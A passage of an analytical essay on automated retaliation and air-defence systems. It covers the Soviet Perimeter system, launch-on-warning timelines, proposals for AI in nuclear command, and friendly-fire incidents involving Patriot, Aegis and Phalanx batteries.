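Yarynich thought a crew might refuse. In Hoffman's book he imagines a young lieutenant colonel who feels the explosions above him and sees no sense in destroying the other half of the world. Yarynich said he wouldn't launch in that officer's place. Refusing would prevent a launch, since nothing would happen unless the crew acted. The officers would also have more time than a president facing incoming missiles. But they could feel that bombs had gone off without knowing who had sent them, whether the attack was over, or whether a surviving leader somewhere was trying to end the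 war.

### The version without a crew

According to Hoffman, Soviet planners used the name Dead Hand for a design without the officers. They abandoned it because even they thought it too risky to let a computer make the decision.

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains conflicting accounts that two men who were well placed to know gave to American interviewers. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in December 1992 that an automatic system was in place. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would launch the command rockets without anyone needing to push a button. When asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he said the system was off and the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

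Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed this automatic trigger. The director of his institute and the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down on Korobushin's advice. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the trigger "was never realized".

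Surikov's version is probably more accurate. He had little to gain by saying that his superiors had rejected his work, and his account agrees with those of Hoffman and Yarynich. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, also treats the crewless system as a proposal that the Soviet Union didn't adopt. Korobushin was answering a question about an American policy of targeting Soviet leaders, so he had a reason to make retaliation sound certain. He may also have been describing Perimeter and left out the crew, since the record of his interview is a summary from notes. Some doubt remains, because in June 1993 Vitalii Kataev, an arms adviser to the party's Central Committee, described automatic triggers at each command rocket.

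If Surikov and Hoffman are right, the Soviet command let a machine send the launch order to the missiles, bypassing every crew in the field, but wanted a few officers to judge whether the country was under nuclear attack and leaderless.

### What is known of Perimeter today

According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's missile forces, said in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, later said Russia had improved it. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* points out that nobody knows what he meant by that. In 2020 President Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", The Moscow Times (2020) reported.

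Ryabikhin also repeats an unconfirmed claim that AI software runs the central part of Perimeter, but says that official sources have disclosed nothing about how the system works. Outside descriptions still differ about the crew. Experts called Perimeter entirely automatic for years, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger For Its ICBMs*. Part of the confusion is over the word "automatic", since a system that needs no order from the country's leaders at the time of launch may still need one from a lieutenant colonel.

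Russia's early warning system is better evidence of automation. Its designers originally planned to give satellite operators a visual channel, so that a person could judge the images alongside the computer, but they later removed it. According to Ryabikhin, the chief designers argued that first-rate professionals had written the algorithm and kept testing it, while an operator had less training and might be emotional. This is the claim that people decide by writing the rule, and the designers who made it had written such a rule themselves. The system now raises the level of threat automatically. The operator reports the warning through a separate channel and can argue that it is an error, so someone in Petrov's position could object to the warning but not stop it at the first step.

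### Launch on warning, minute by minute

Launch on warning needs no automatic machinery, because officers assess the alarm, the president decides, and crews fire the missiles. The policy can still work like a trigger if the president has time for little more than accepting what the sensors report and choosing an option that planners wrote years before. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'*, a hostile magazine article from the early 1980s, said the version most often considered would give the president only a "yes-no" choice.

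In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) describes the US procedure once the officers' conferences reach the president. A military aide carries the strike plans. The president proves his identity with codes from a card and selects an option, and the Pentagon's command centre sends the encrypted order. According to Hays, the warning time is 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental attacks, but only minutes for missiles launched from submarines.

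The table shows how such a procedure uses up the time. It assumes one minute to detect the launch, four to assess it, three to reach and brief the president, and four at the end to send the order and get missiles out of their silos. These figures are illustrative, and a real crisis could go faster or slower.

| Minutes after the enemy's launch | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight | Submarine near the coast, 10-minute flight |
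|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Officers finish a first assessment | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The president has heard the options | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Last useful order to launch from silos | 26 | 11 | 6 |
| First warhead lands | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| **Time left for the president** | **18 minutes** | **3 minutes** | **None** |

In the last column, the deadline passes two minutes before the president has heard the options. The middle column matches the lower end of Brzezinski's estimate of three to seven minutes. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

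Korobushin gave Hines and colleagues the Soviet timings. Satellites would detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders would treat it as confirmed only when radars had established the missiles' path, about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and Soviet missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. Leaders would therefore have had at most about 12 minutes and 45 seconds to decide after radar confirmation. Korobushin thought this was plenty, even if they took more than ten minutes.

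Russia's system sends an alert to three briefcases, held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Permission to launch requires codes from at least two of them, so they would spend some of the time available for a decision contacting one another. During the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, the three held an emergency teleconference and watched the rocket's flight on their terminals. The episode ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*.

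Waiting for a second sensor therefore takes up much of the time available to decide. An American president with 18 minutes would have 10 left after waiting for radars that confirmed the attack as late as the Soviet ones did. Better satellites can't add much time, because current ones already detect a launch within about a minute. Faster assessment could add a few minutes, provided officers don't use the time saved to set an earlier deadline.

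The deadline comes from an earlier human choice. It applies to missiles in silos, whose positions an enemy knows, but submarines at sea could still fire the next day. Official policy was to be able to absorb an attack, but General Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command, told the writer Jonathan Schell that planners had built a process that strongly biased the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. If he was right, the planners largely made the decision when they wrote a war plan that depended on the silos. The president could still veto a launch, but only within minutes and against the plan.

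Hays writes that U.S. plans include launching on warning, launching after the first explosions, and waiting until the whole attack is over, and that the United States deliberately doesn't say which it would choose.

### Authority given to commanders in advance

American presidents also prepared for their own deaths by delegating authority to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower authorised his forces to use them for air defence, mainly against Soviet bombers approaching the United States. He approved a broader authorisation in 1957, and by the end of 1959 senior commanders had instructions allowing them to retaliate after a nuclear attack if there was no time or no way to get the president's decision. Fewer people held the authority to retaliate, and its conditions were stricter, as one would expect given that a mistaken retaliation would do more harm than a mistaken interception.

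When John Kennedy took office in 1961, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander facing substantial Soviet military action might start a nuclear war on his own if he couldn't reach the president. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the Pentagon, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that atmospheric conditions regularly cut communications there, and that the admiral in charge had delegated his authority to officers below him.

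The instructions could also direct retaliation against a country that had not attacked. Declassified notes of a White House meeting in October 1968 show that the standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to change this rule, which had been in place for several years. They recommended the change partly because the attack might have come from only one of the two countries, or might have been conventional.

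Blair called this delegation America's version of the doomsday machine, with fewer gadgets and more people. Its conditions, a loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions at home, resembled Perimeter's. He traced such arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed they were still in effect in 1993.

A commander with delegated authority has a more meaningful choice about a particular attack than an automatic trigger would leave to anyone. He can ask which country attacked, try another telephone line, or wait for morning. But delegation also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war through panic or a misunderstanding. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control official, says that Russia automated because it didn't trust its people to carry out the order, whereas the United States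 is confident that its own would. This is one former American official's interpretation of Russian motives, though it is consistent with a machine that bypasses the silo crews.

In a third arrangement, each British prime minister writes sealed "letters of last resort" to the captains of the missile submarines, who open them if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister decides without knowing anything about the attack, much like someone who sets a trigger in advance. But the prime minister can also leave the decision to the captain's judgement, which a trigger does not allow. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

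### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* on the website War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time between detection and impact until a president could no longer respond. They suggested a system based on AI, "with predetermined response decisions", that would detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the nuclear forces in the time available.

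Like the crewless Dead Hand, the proposal would remove people from the moment of decision. Perimeter waits for explosions, but Lowther and McGiffin's argument about lost minutes suggests a system that could act on a warning, which would expose it to the false alarms that Perimeter's design avoids. The phrase "predetermined response decisions" implies that a president would choose the responses beforehand, but as they describe the system, the software would decide whether the attack was real.

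Asked about the article a month later, Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that no one supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that his immediate answer to this idea was no. Other critics replied that the software would lack real attacks to train on, and that American submarines already guaranteed retaliation. McGuire similarly argues in ChinaTalk that removing the human decision would add "substantial risk for minimal benefit", because the United States has already planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders.

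The 10-minute column shows that Lowther and McGiffin were right about the arithmetic. If the president must respond before impact, every human procedure may be too slow. But their conclusion follows only if a response before impact is necessary, and they did discuss the alternative of relying on retaliation after an attack. A country whose submarines survive doesn't need to launch its silo-based missiles before they are hit.

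### AI in nuclear command

No government has announced plans to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said more simply that people should control the decision. Congress added that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a presidential order. That wording goes further because it appears to also require people to act after the president has decided.

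These promises still allow many uses of AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to Hays. McGuire thinks AI belongs throughout the warning and communications systems and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. His co-guest on the podcast, the former White House official Pranay Vaddi, suggests that AI could give a president a few more minutes, track which targets other weapons have already destroyed, and recommend strike options.

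A president who chooses from three options that software has selected has less of a choice than one who knows what the software left out. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries more about such indirect effects than about an automatic launch, which he considers fairly easy to prohibit. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary intelligence systems feed information into them. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, and the summary might reach the president through several other documents with no sign of where it came from. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would give the president a reason to ask for the original reports, but there would be no time to read them if the president had only three minutes left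 to decide.

Vaddi also describes a more distant possibility, in which a president could approve a general plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces and autonomous weapons already in the region would find the launchers themselves. The United States has no nuclear weapons of this kind. If it built them, the president would decide to attack without choosing the individual targets, whereas in an automatic strike on a fixed list, the targets are chosen in advance and the launch is automatic.

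### Automated cyber counterattack

Radar can trace a missile's path back towards its source, but the apparent source of a cyberattack can be false. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked secrets of the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a programme called MonsterMind to the journalist James Bamford in *The Most Wanted Man in the World* (Wired, August 2014). Software would watch internet traffic entering the United States for patterns that indicated an attack and automatically block the attack. According to Snowden, it could also fire back without human involvement.

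The first function is interception, because the software stops the hostile traffic. The second is return fire. It shares the weakness of the howitzer that shells a computed launch point, but the problem is worse because attackers usually route their traffic through other people's computers. Snowden gave the example of someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia, leading the United States to shoot back at a Russian hospital.

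A hacker can easily route attacks through a hospital's computer from another continent, as often as he likes, while a mortar crew that wants to draw fire onto a school has to drive there. An automatic counterattack would therefore let an outsider choose its target. It is also hard to argue that "the attacker set it off" when the attacker wanted the counterattack and will not suffer the consequences.

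Snowden also objected on privacy grounds, saying the software would have to analyse practically all communications arriving from abroad to recognise hostile traffic. The NSA declined to comment, and no published document shows whether the programme ever struck back at anyone. The evidence for MonsterMind rests on Snowden's description and is much thinner than the evidence for Perimeter. Even if his description is wrong, faked origins would be a problem for any automatic counterattack that identified its target by where the traffic seemed to come from.

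### Who kept which decision

| Scheme | Writes the rule | Arms the system | Confirms the alarm | Can veto | Can recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter with a crew | General Staff and designers | National leadership | Officers in the bunker | The same officers, if their orders allow it | Nobody, in any published account |
| Perimeter without a crew | General Staff and designers | National leadership | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
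| Launch on warning | Military planners, under the president's guidance | President and commanders, by keeping missiles on alert | Duty officers, then senior officers | President | Nobody |
| Delegation to US commanders | President | President, by issuing the instructions | Commander | Commander | Commander, for bombers only |
| British letters | Prime minister | Prime minister | Submarine captain | Captain, if the letter leaves him the choice | Nobody |
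| The 2019 proposal | President, presumably | President, presumably | Nobody | Not specified | Nobody |
| MonsterMind's counterattack, as Snowden described it | NSA staff | NSA staff | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

People write the rule and arm the system in every row, so the middle columns show which schemes leave a meaningful choice. The last column is nearly empty, which makes whoever can veto the launch more important.

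### Whether an assured second strike gives leaders time to wait

Defenders of Perimeter have a good argument that it made nuclear war less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway can wait to see whether anything explodes, instead of launching on a warning that may be false for fear of losing the ability to retaliate. Yarynich took this view, telling Thompson that Perimeter could cool down "all these hotheads and extremists" because the attackers would face punishment whatever happened. Its secrecy didn't matter for this purpose, because only Soviet leaders had to believe in it. To deter an enemy, they would have had to tell the enemy about it.

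The logic is sound, within limits. In the timetable, a launch order must come before impact only because the silos are vulnerable. If enough weapons and a way to order their use survive, the order can come after impact.

Korobushin's and Surikov's accounts are less encouraging, because they suggest that the Soviet Union acquired Perimeter without becoming much more willing to wait before launching. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that his forces had spent billions of roubles preparing to launch while American missiles were still in flight, and asked why else they would have needed missiles ready in 60 seconds. Surikov said that the best-informed Soviet leaders preferred to strike first because they didn't trust their weapons and communications to survive an attack. Podvig disagrees, and holds that Soviet forces would have waited for explosions in any case. If he is right, Perimeter suited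 the existing plan and had fewer impatient people to restrain than Yarynich supposed. Korobushin knew the equipment, and it could launch early, but that doesn't prove that leaders intended to use it that way.

The United States has had missile submarines at sea since 1960, yet Blair found it keeping thousands of warheads ready for immediate launch in 1993, and its plans still include launching on warning. One reason is that American strategy aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces as well as to punish an attack, so planners want to use the silo missiles before losing them. A country with an assured second strike can wait before retaliating, but it may still plan not to.

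Waiting also moves the decision to someone else if the leader dies. A president who refuses to launch on an uncertain warning has made a meaningful choice about that warning. If the warning turns out to be true, a commander, a submarine captain or three officers in a concrete globe may decide whether to retaliate. This is probably a good trade, but only if they are free to refuse. They would be responding to real explosions rather than to a warning that a faulty chip might have caused.

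The benefit of waiting could also shrink. McGuire doubts that submarines hundreds of feet long can stay hidden over the next five to ten years as AI gets better at picking faint signals out of noise. Vaddi doesn't think transparent oceans are close, but he says that even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces. Leaders may react before anyone can find the submarines. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) warns that a state might adopt untested technology or change its nuclear doctrine merely because it believed another state's AI could defeat its ability to retaliate.

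## Automatic air and missile defences in combat

Automatic defences have been shooting at real missiles for decades, whereas no country has used a retaliation scheme in war. The record of these defences is the best evidence for the claim that a reactive machine leaves the choice to people, because the defences normally strike the weapon that triggered them. They have also shot down friendly aircraft, and investigators have published enough about several of those cases to show where the mistakes arose.

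### From detection to firing

The Phalanx gun has one radar to search and another to aim. In automatic mode its computer picks a threat, opens fire, and tracks both the target and its own bullets to correct the aim, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It then assesses whether it has destroyed the target. The U.S. Navy calls it the only deployed weapon of its class that does all this by itself. In manual mode an operator fires the gun. Operators can override the automatic mode, but they have very little time to do so because Phalanx is a last resort against missiles that have got past the ship's other defences.

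The ground-launched Patriot missile system has two modes, which John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on it for over 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight, but automatic mode gives the crew few ways to influence what the computer does between detection and launch. That mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to fight the first minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space.

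Aegis connects the radar of an American cruiser or destroyer to its missiles. The military analyst Paul Scharre explains in his book *Army of None* (2018) that the ship's crew writes rules that match radar contacts by characteristics such as speed, height and heading. In the most automatic of four settings, the ship launches missiles at anything that matches an active rule. A sailor must first turn a key that allows firing, and turning it back prevents further launches.

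All three depend on telling friends from enemies. Military aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponder, which replies to a coded radio signal. A correct reply identifies a friend, but a friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its transponder is broken or the signal used the wrong codes.

### Interceptions that left people no time

In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a cruise missile that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired at it. American officials said the missile had come within about a mile. At 1,000 kilometres an hour, a missile covers a mile in under six seconds. A sailor can decide beforehand to switch the gun on, but in that time could hardly read a display, choose a target and fire.

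Israel's Iron Dome defends against rockets that can reach the towns nearest Gaza about 15 seconds after launch. Its computer calculates where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. The Israeli military says the system stops about 90% of the rockets it targets, though outside physicists have argued that the rate is much lower. Public accounts differ on how often a soldier must approve each launch, so Iron Dome is stronger evidence that computers must time the interceptions than that they need no human supervision.

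Iron Dome has also had a false alarm of the kind that supporters of automatic interception can accept. In March 2018 it launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, which its sensors had misidentified as rockets. Residents ran to shelters and Israel lost some expensive missiles, but nobody died.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. It counted eight clear successes and one probable one, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Even Hawley, one of Patriot's sharpest critics, accepts that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot. He also warns that supervisors who trust the system too little may stop it from firing when it should.

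### The Tornado that matched the profile

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the battery's screen showed a missile heading directly for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend-or-foe signal, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

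So people launched the missile, but they added little to the computer's assessment. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The board also criticised the target profile. Programmers had based it on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made it very broad, and a descending Tornado fitted it. The board thought the profile should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

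The crew had about a minute according to the British board, but less than 10 seconds according to an Army report by Hawley (2007), *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The two times may be measured from different points, perhaps the first sign of the track and its classification as a missile. The difference matters because a crew with a minute could have asked a neighbouring battery what it saw.

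This crew would have had trouble asking its headquarters, which it could reach only by radio through another battery because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had passed a check on the ground, but there is no firm evidence that it responded to any signal during the mission. The board suspected a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.

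The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news release. That seems fair to the crew, but the people who wrote the profile months or years earlier, without this war in mind, had already made much of the decision.

### The order that launched a missile

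After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before each launch. They left Patriot's computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This sensible attempt to restore a human decision failed within two weeks.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars* that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the false track's predicted position, it switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

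No one decided to fire, although someone had given an order. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, and he doubts the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. A Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database says a military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries. The operators may well have made mistakes, but the ambiguous order led to a launch because of how the modes were arranged.

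The case is also an exception to the earlier point that in interception the target is the trigger. A false electronic track triggered the launch, but the interceptor targeted an aircraft that had played no part in it. This can happen when an interceptor searches for its own target near the end of its flight.

### Two errors in 11 engagements, or in 41,000 flights

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley called this 18% error rate unacceptable in a 2007 report, but the figure is very uncertain because there were so few engagements. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

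The Defense Science Board used a different comparison. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days it studied, so the two losses amount to one in about 20,000 flights. The board also estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, which makes the error rate tiny by that measure.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A pilot wants to know the risk per flight, while someone deciding whether to let the computer fire wants to know how likely it is that an object classified as a missile really is one. The nearest available figure for that is nine out of 11. This is far higher than the chance that a nuclear alarm is real, mainly because Iraq was launching missiles that month.

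Patriot still had to distinguish a few enemy missiles from a very large number of friendly aircraft. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one and said the encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. If the IFF had failed on only 1% of flights, 410 friendly flights would have been silent, compared with nine Iraqi missiles. A profile that counted silence as a sign of hostility would then have needed very good evidence from other sources to tell them apart.

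The board's full report is classified, and its public summary omits how many hours each battery spent in automatic mode, how often an operator stopped a mistaken launch, and how many friendly aircraft briefly matched a missile profile. Without those numbers, outsiders can't compare automatic with semi-automatic firing. The summary does describe an American aircraft firing on a Patriot battery that was mistaken for an enemy one.

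### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, immediately withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its specific approval for every shot. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq fired no more that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley points out that approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. The new rule formally restored a human decision, but in practice it might have kept Patriot from firing at all.

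The British recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training. Training was a particular weakness. For 12 years Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

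The Army then tried moving firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger command post modelled on the control rooms of Aegis ships. It tested the command post, along with new software, in 2006. Hawley reported that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test.

By 2017, Patriot crews were learning to question the computer's classification, and Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army had accepted the system could be wrong. But training hadn't become much longer, and similar mistakes still happened in tests when events departed from the script. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he found this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the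 console.

The general who commanded the Army's air defence centre described a Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Experiments suggest that people who supervise other systems have the same problem.

### The Vincennes and data that people misread

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

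The crew believed that the Airbus was an F-14 fighter descending towards them, but the investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that it was climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty also found the Pentagon's first public account wrong in saying that the plane was diving and outside the civilian air corridor. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, based on leaked findings, reported that sailors under the pressure of combat had misread the radar data and passed the mistake to Rogers.

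This may be the best case for letting a computer fire. The ship's systems had the right altitude, and a rule to fire only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner. But a captain in a gun battle might just as easily have activated a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within a set distance and didn't answer warnings. That rule would have shot down the airliner too, because it hadn't answered the ship's warnings.

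The equipment was also partly at fault. The displays gave altitude as a number but didn't show whether it was rising or falling, so sailors had to compare successive readings in the middle of a battle. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, uses the Vincennes and 2003 Patriot cases to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to disasters for which crews usually get the blame. Defence secretary Frank Carlucci seems to have accepted at the time that the equipment was part of the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that he promised changes to the displays as well as psychological tests for Aegis operators. No officer or sailor faced discipline, and an endorsement in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) directed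 that one administrative censure be withdrawn.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automated features in air defence systems, examines the Vincennes shootdown alongside two later airliner disasters. A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020, killing 176. In all three cases a crew, not an automatic mode, launched the missile, and 764 people died in total. Three people died in the two Patriot cases. The comparison shows that a person's approval is weak protection when that person has already mistaken the target. It doesn't prove that automatic firing is safer, because commanders have good reason not to use automatic modes where airliners fly.

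### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

An incident involving the cruiser USS Gettysburg shared some features with both cases. On 22 December 2024, after a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the cruiser fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of one jet ejected, and the jet was lost. The missile fired at the other jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

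The captain decided to fire, believing the jets were anti-ship missiles. Investigators called the decision "neither responsible nor prudent", according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. But his equipment had misled him more than the Vincennes's equipment had misled Rogers. The datalink that shared aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF had been failing on and off for weeks, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. They thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and their system labelled the two jets "unknown".

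People also had a chance to veto. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have helped only the second crew, who narrowly escaped. The ship had already targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

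U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasised training, cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" for the captain. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and The War Zone reports that the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The loss of one aircraft against 200 attacks is not enough to judge the ships' record, because the figure omits how many friendly flights they tracked and how often they almost fired.

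As far as anyone can tell, people also caused the Gulf cases of 2026. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the night of 1–2 March, and all six crew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, blamed Kuwaiti air defences, a term that could include a ground battery in an automatic mode. But AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter had probably fired on them while responding to a possible drone attack. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*, wrote that one pilot had launched three missiles.

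An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a Central Command statement quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The pilot survived, and the investigation is still open. The Pentagon announced at the same time that it would use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire", the Associated Press reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026).

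| Case | Who or what fired | State of the information | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Captain's order | Mostly right, but the crew misread it | 290 |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew, trusting the computer | Aircraft classified as a missile | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot launcher in automatic mode, after an order to get ready | Track of a missile that didn't exist | 1 |
| Super Hornet, 2024 | Captain's order | Faulty IFF and datalink, jets labelled "unknown" | 0 |
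| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Probably a Kuwaiti pilot | Not public | 0 |
| F-16, 2026 | Another American aircraft | Not public | 0 |

A system fired automatically in only one of these cases. The crews that shot down the Tornado and the Super Hornet were largely acting on what their systems showed them, so their decisions to fire weren't independent human judgements. If the Gettysburg had been on its most automatic setting, the outcome would have depended on whether its active rules covered an "unknown" contact flying like a cruise missile.

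### When interception is safer

A narrow target profile helps prevent mistakes, but some automatic defences have wide ones. Phalanx engages fast, low-flying aircraft as well as missiles, and its current version can also fire at helicopters, drones and small boats. Each added target type gives the ship more protection but also increases the number of harmless things the gun could fire at by mistake. Even a narrow profile can't prevent every mistake. Ballistic missiles move very differently from aircraft, yet in April 2003 interference produced a convincing false track of a ballistic missile.

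The surroundings matter as much as the profile. Hawley thinks Safeguard's logic was reasonable at the edge of space, where little else would be flying, but the same logic was dangerous in Patriot's crowded lower airspace. Ships have this problem too. In 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett's Phalanx fired at chaff, the metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse missiles, and a few rounds hit the Missouri.

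If errors occur at a steady rate, using automatic mode for less time reduces the risk proportionally. If all 60 Patriot units had operated throughout the 30 days of combat in 2003, they would have logged 1,800 battery-days, or one lost aircraft for every 900 battery-days. Restricting automatic mode to one hour a day would reduce this to one loss every 21,600 battery-days, or about 59 years for a single battery. But a commander has to know which hour to choose. Errors also tend to occur during attacks, when crews are busiest and most likely to have switched automatic mode on.

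The last condition is that the object the weapon hits should itself be the threat. Iron Dome tests this well by calculating where a rocket will land, because a rocket on course for a town is dangerous whoever fired it and whatever they intended. The Tornado seemed to pass a similar test because it was heading towards the battery, but it was flying that way only to return to its base.

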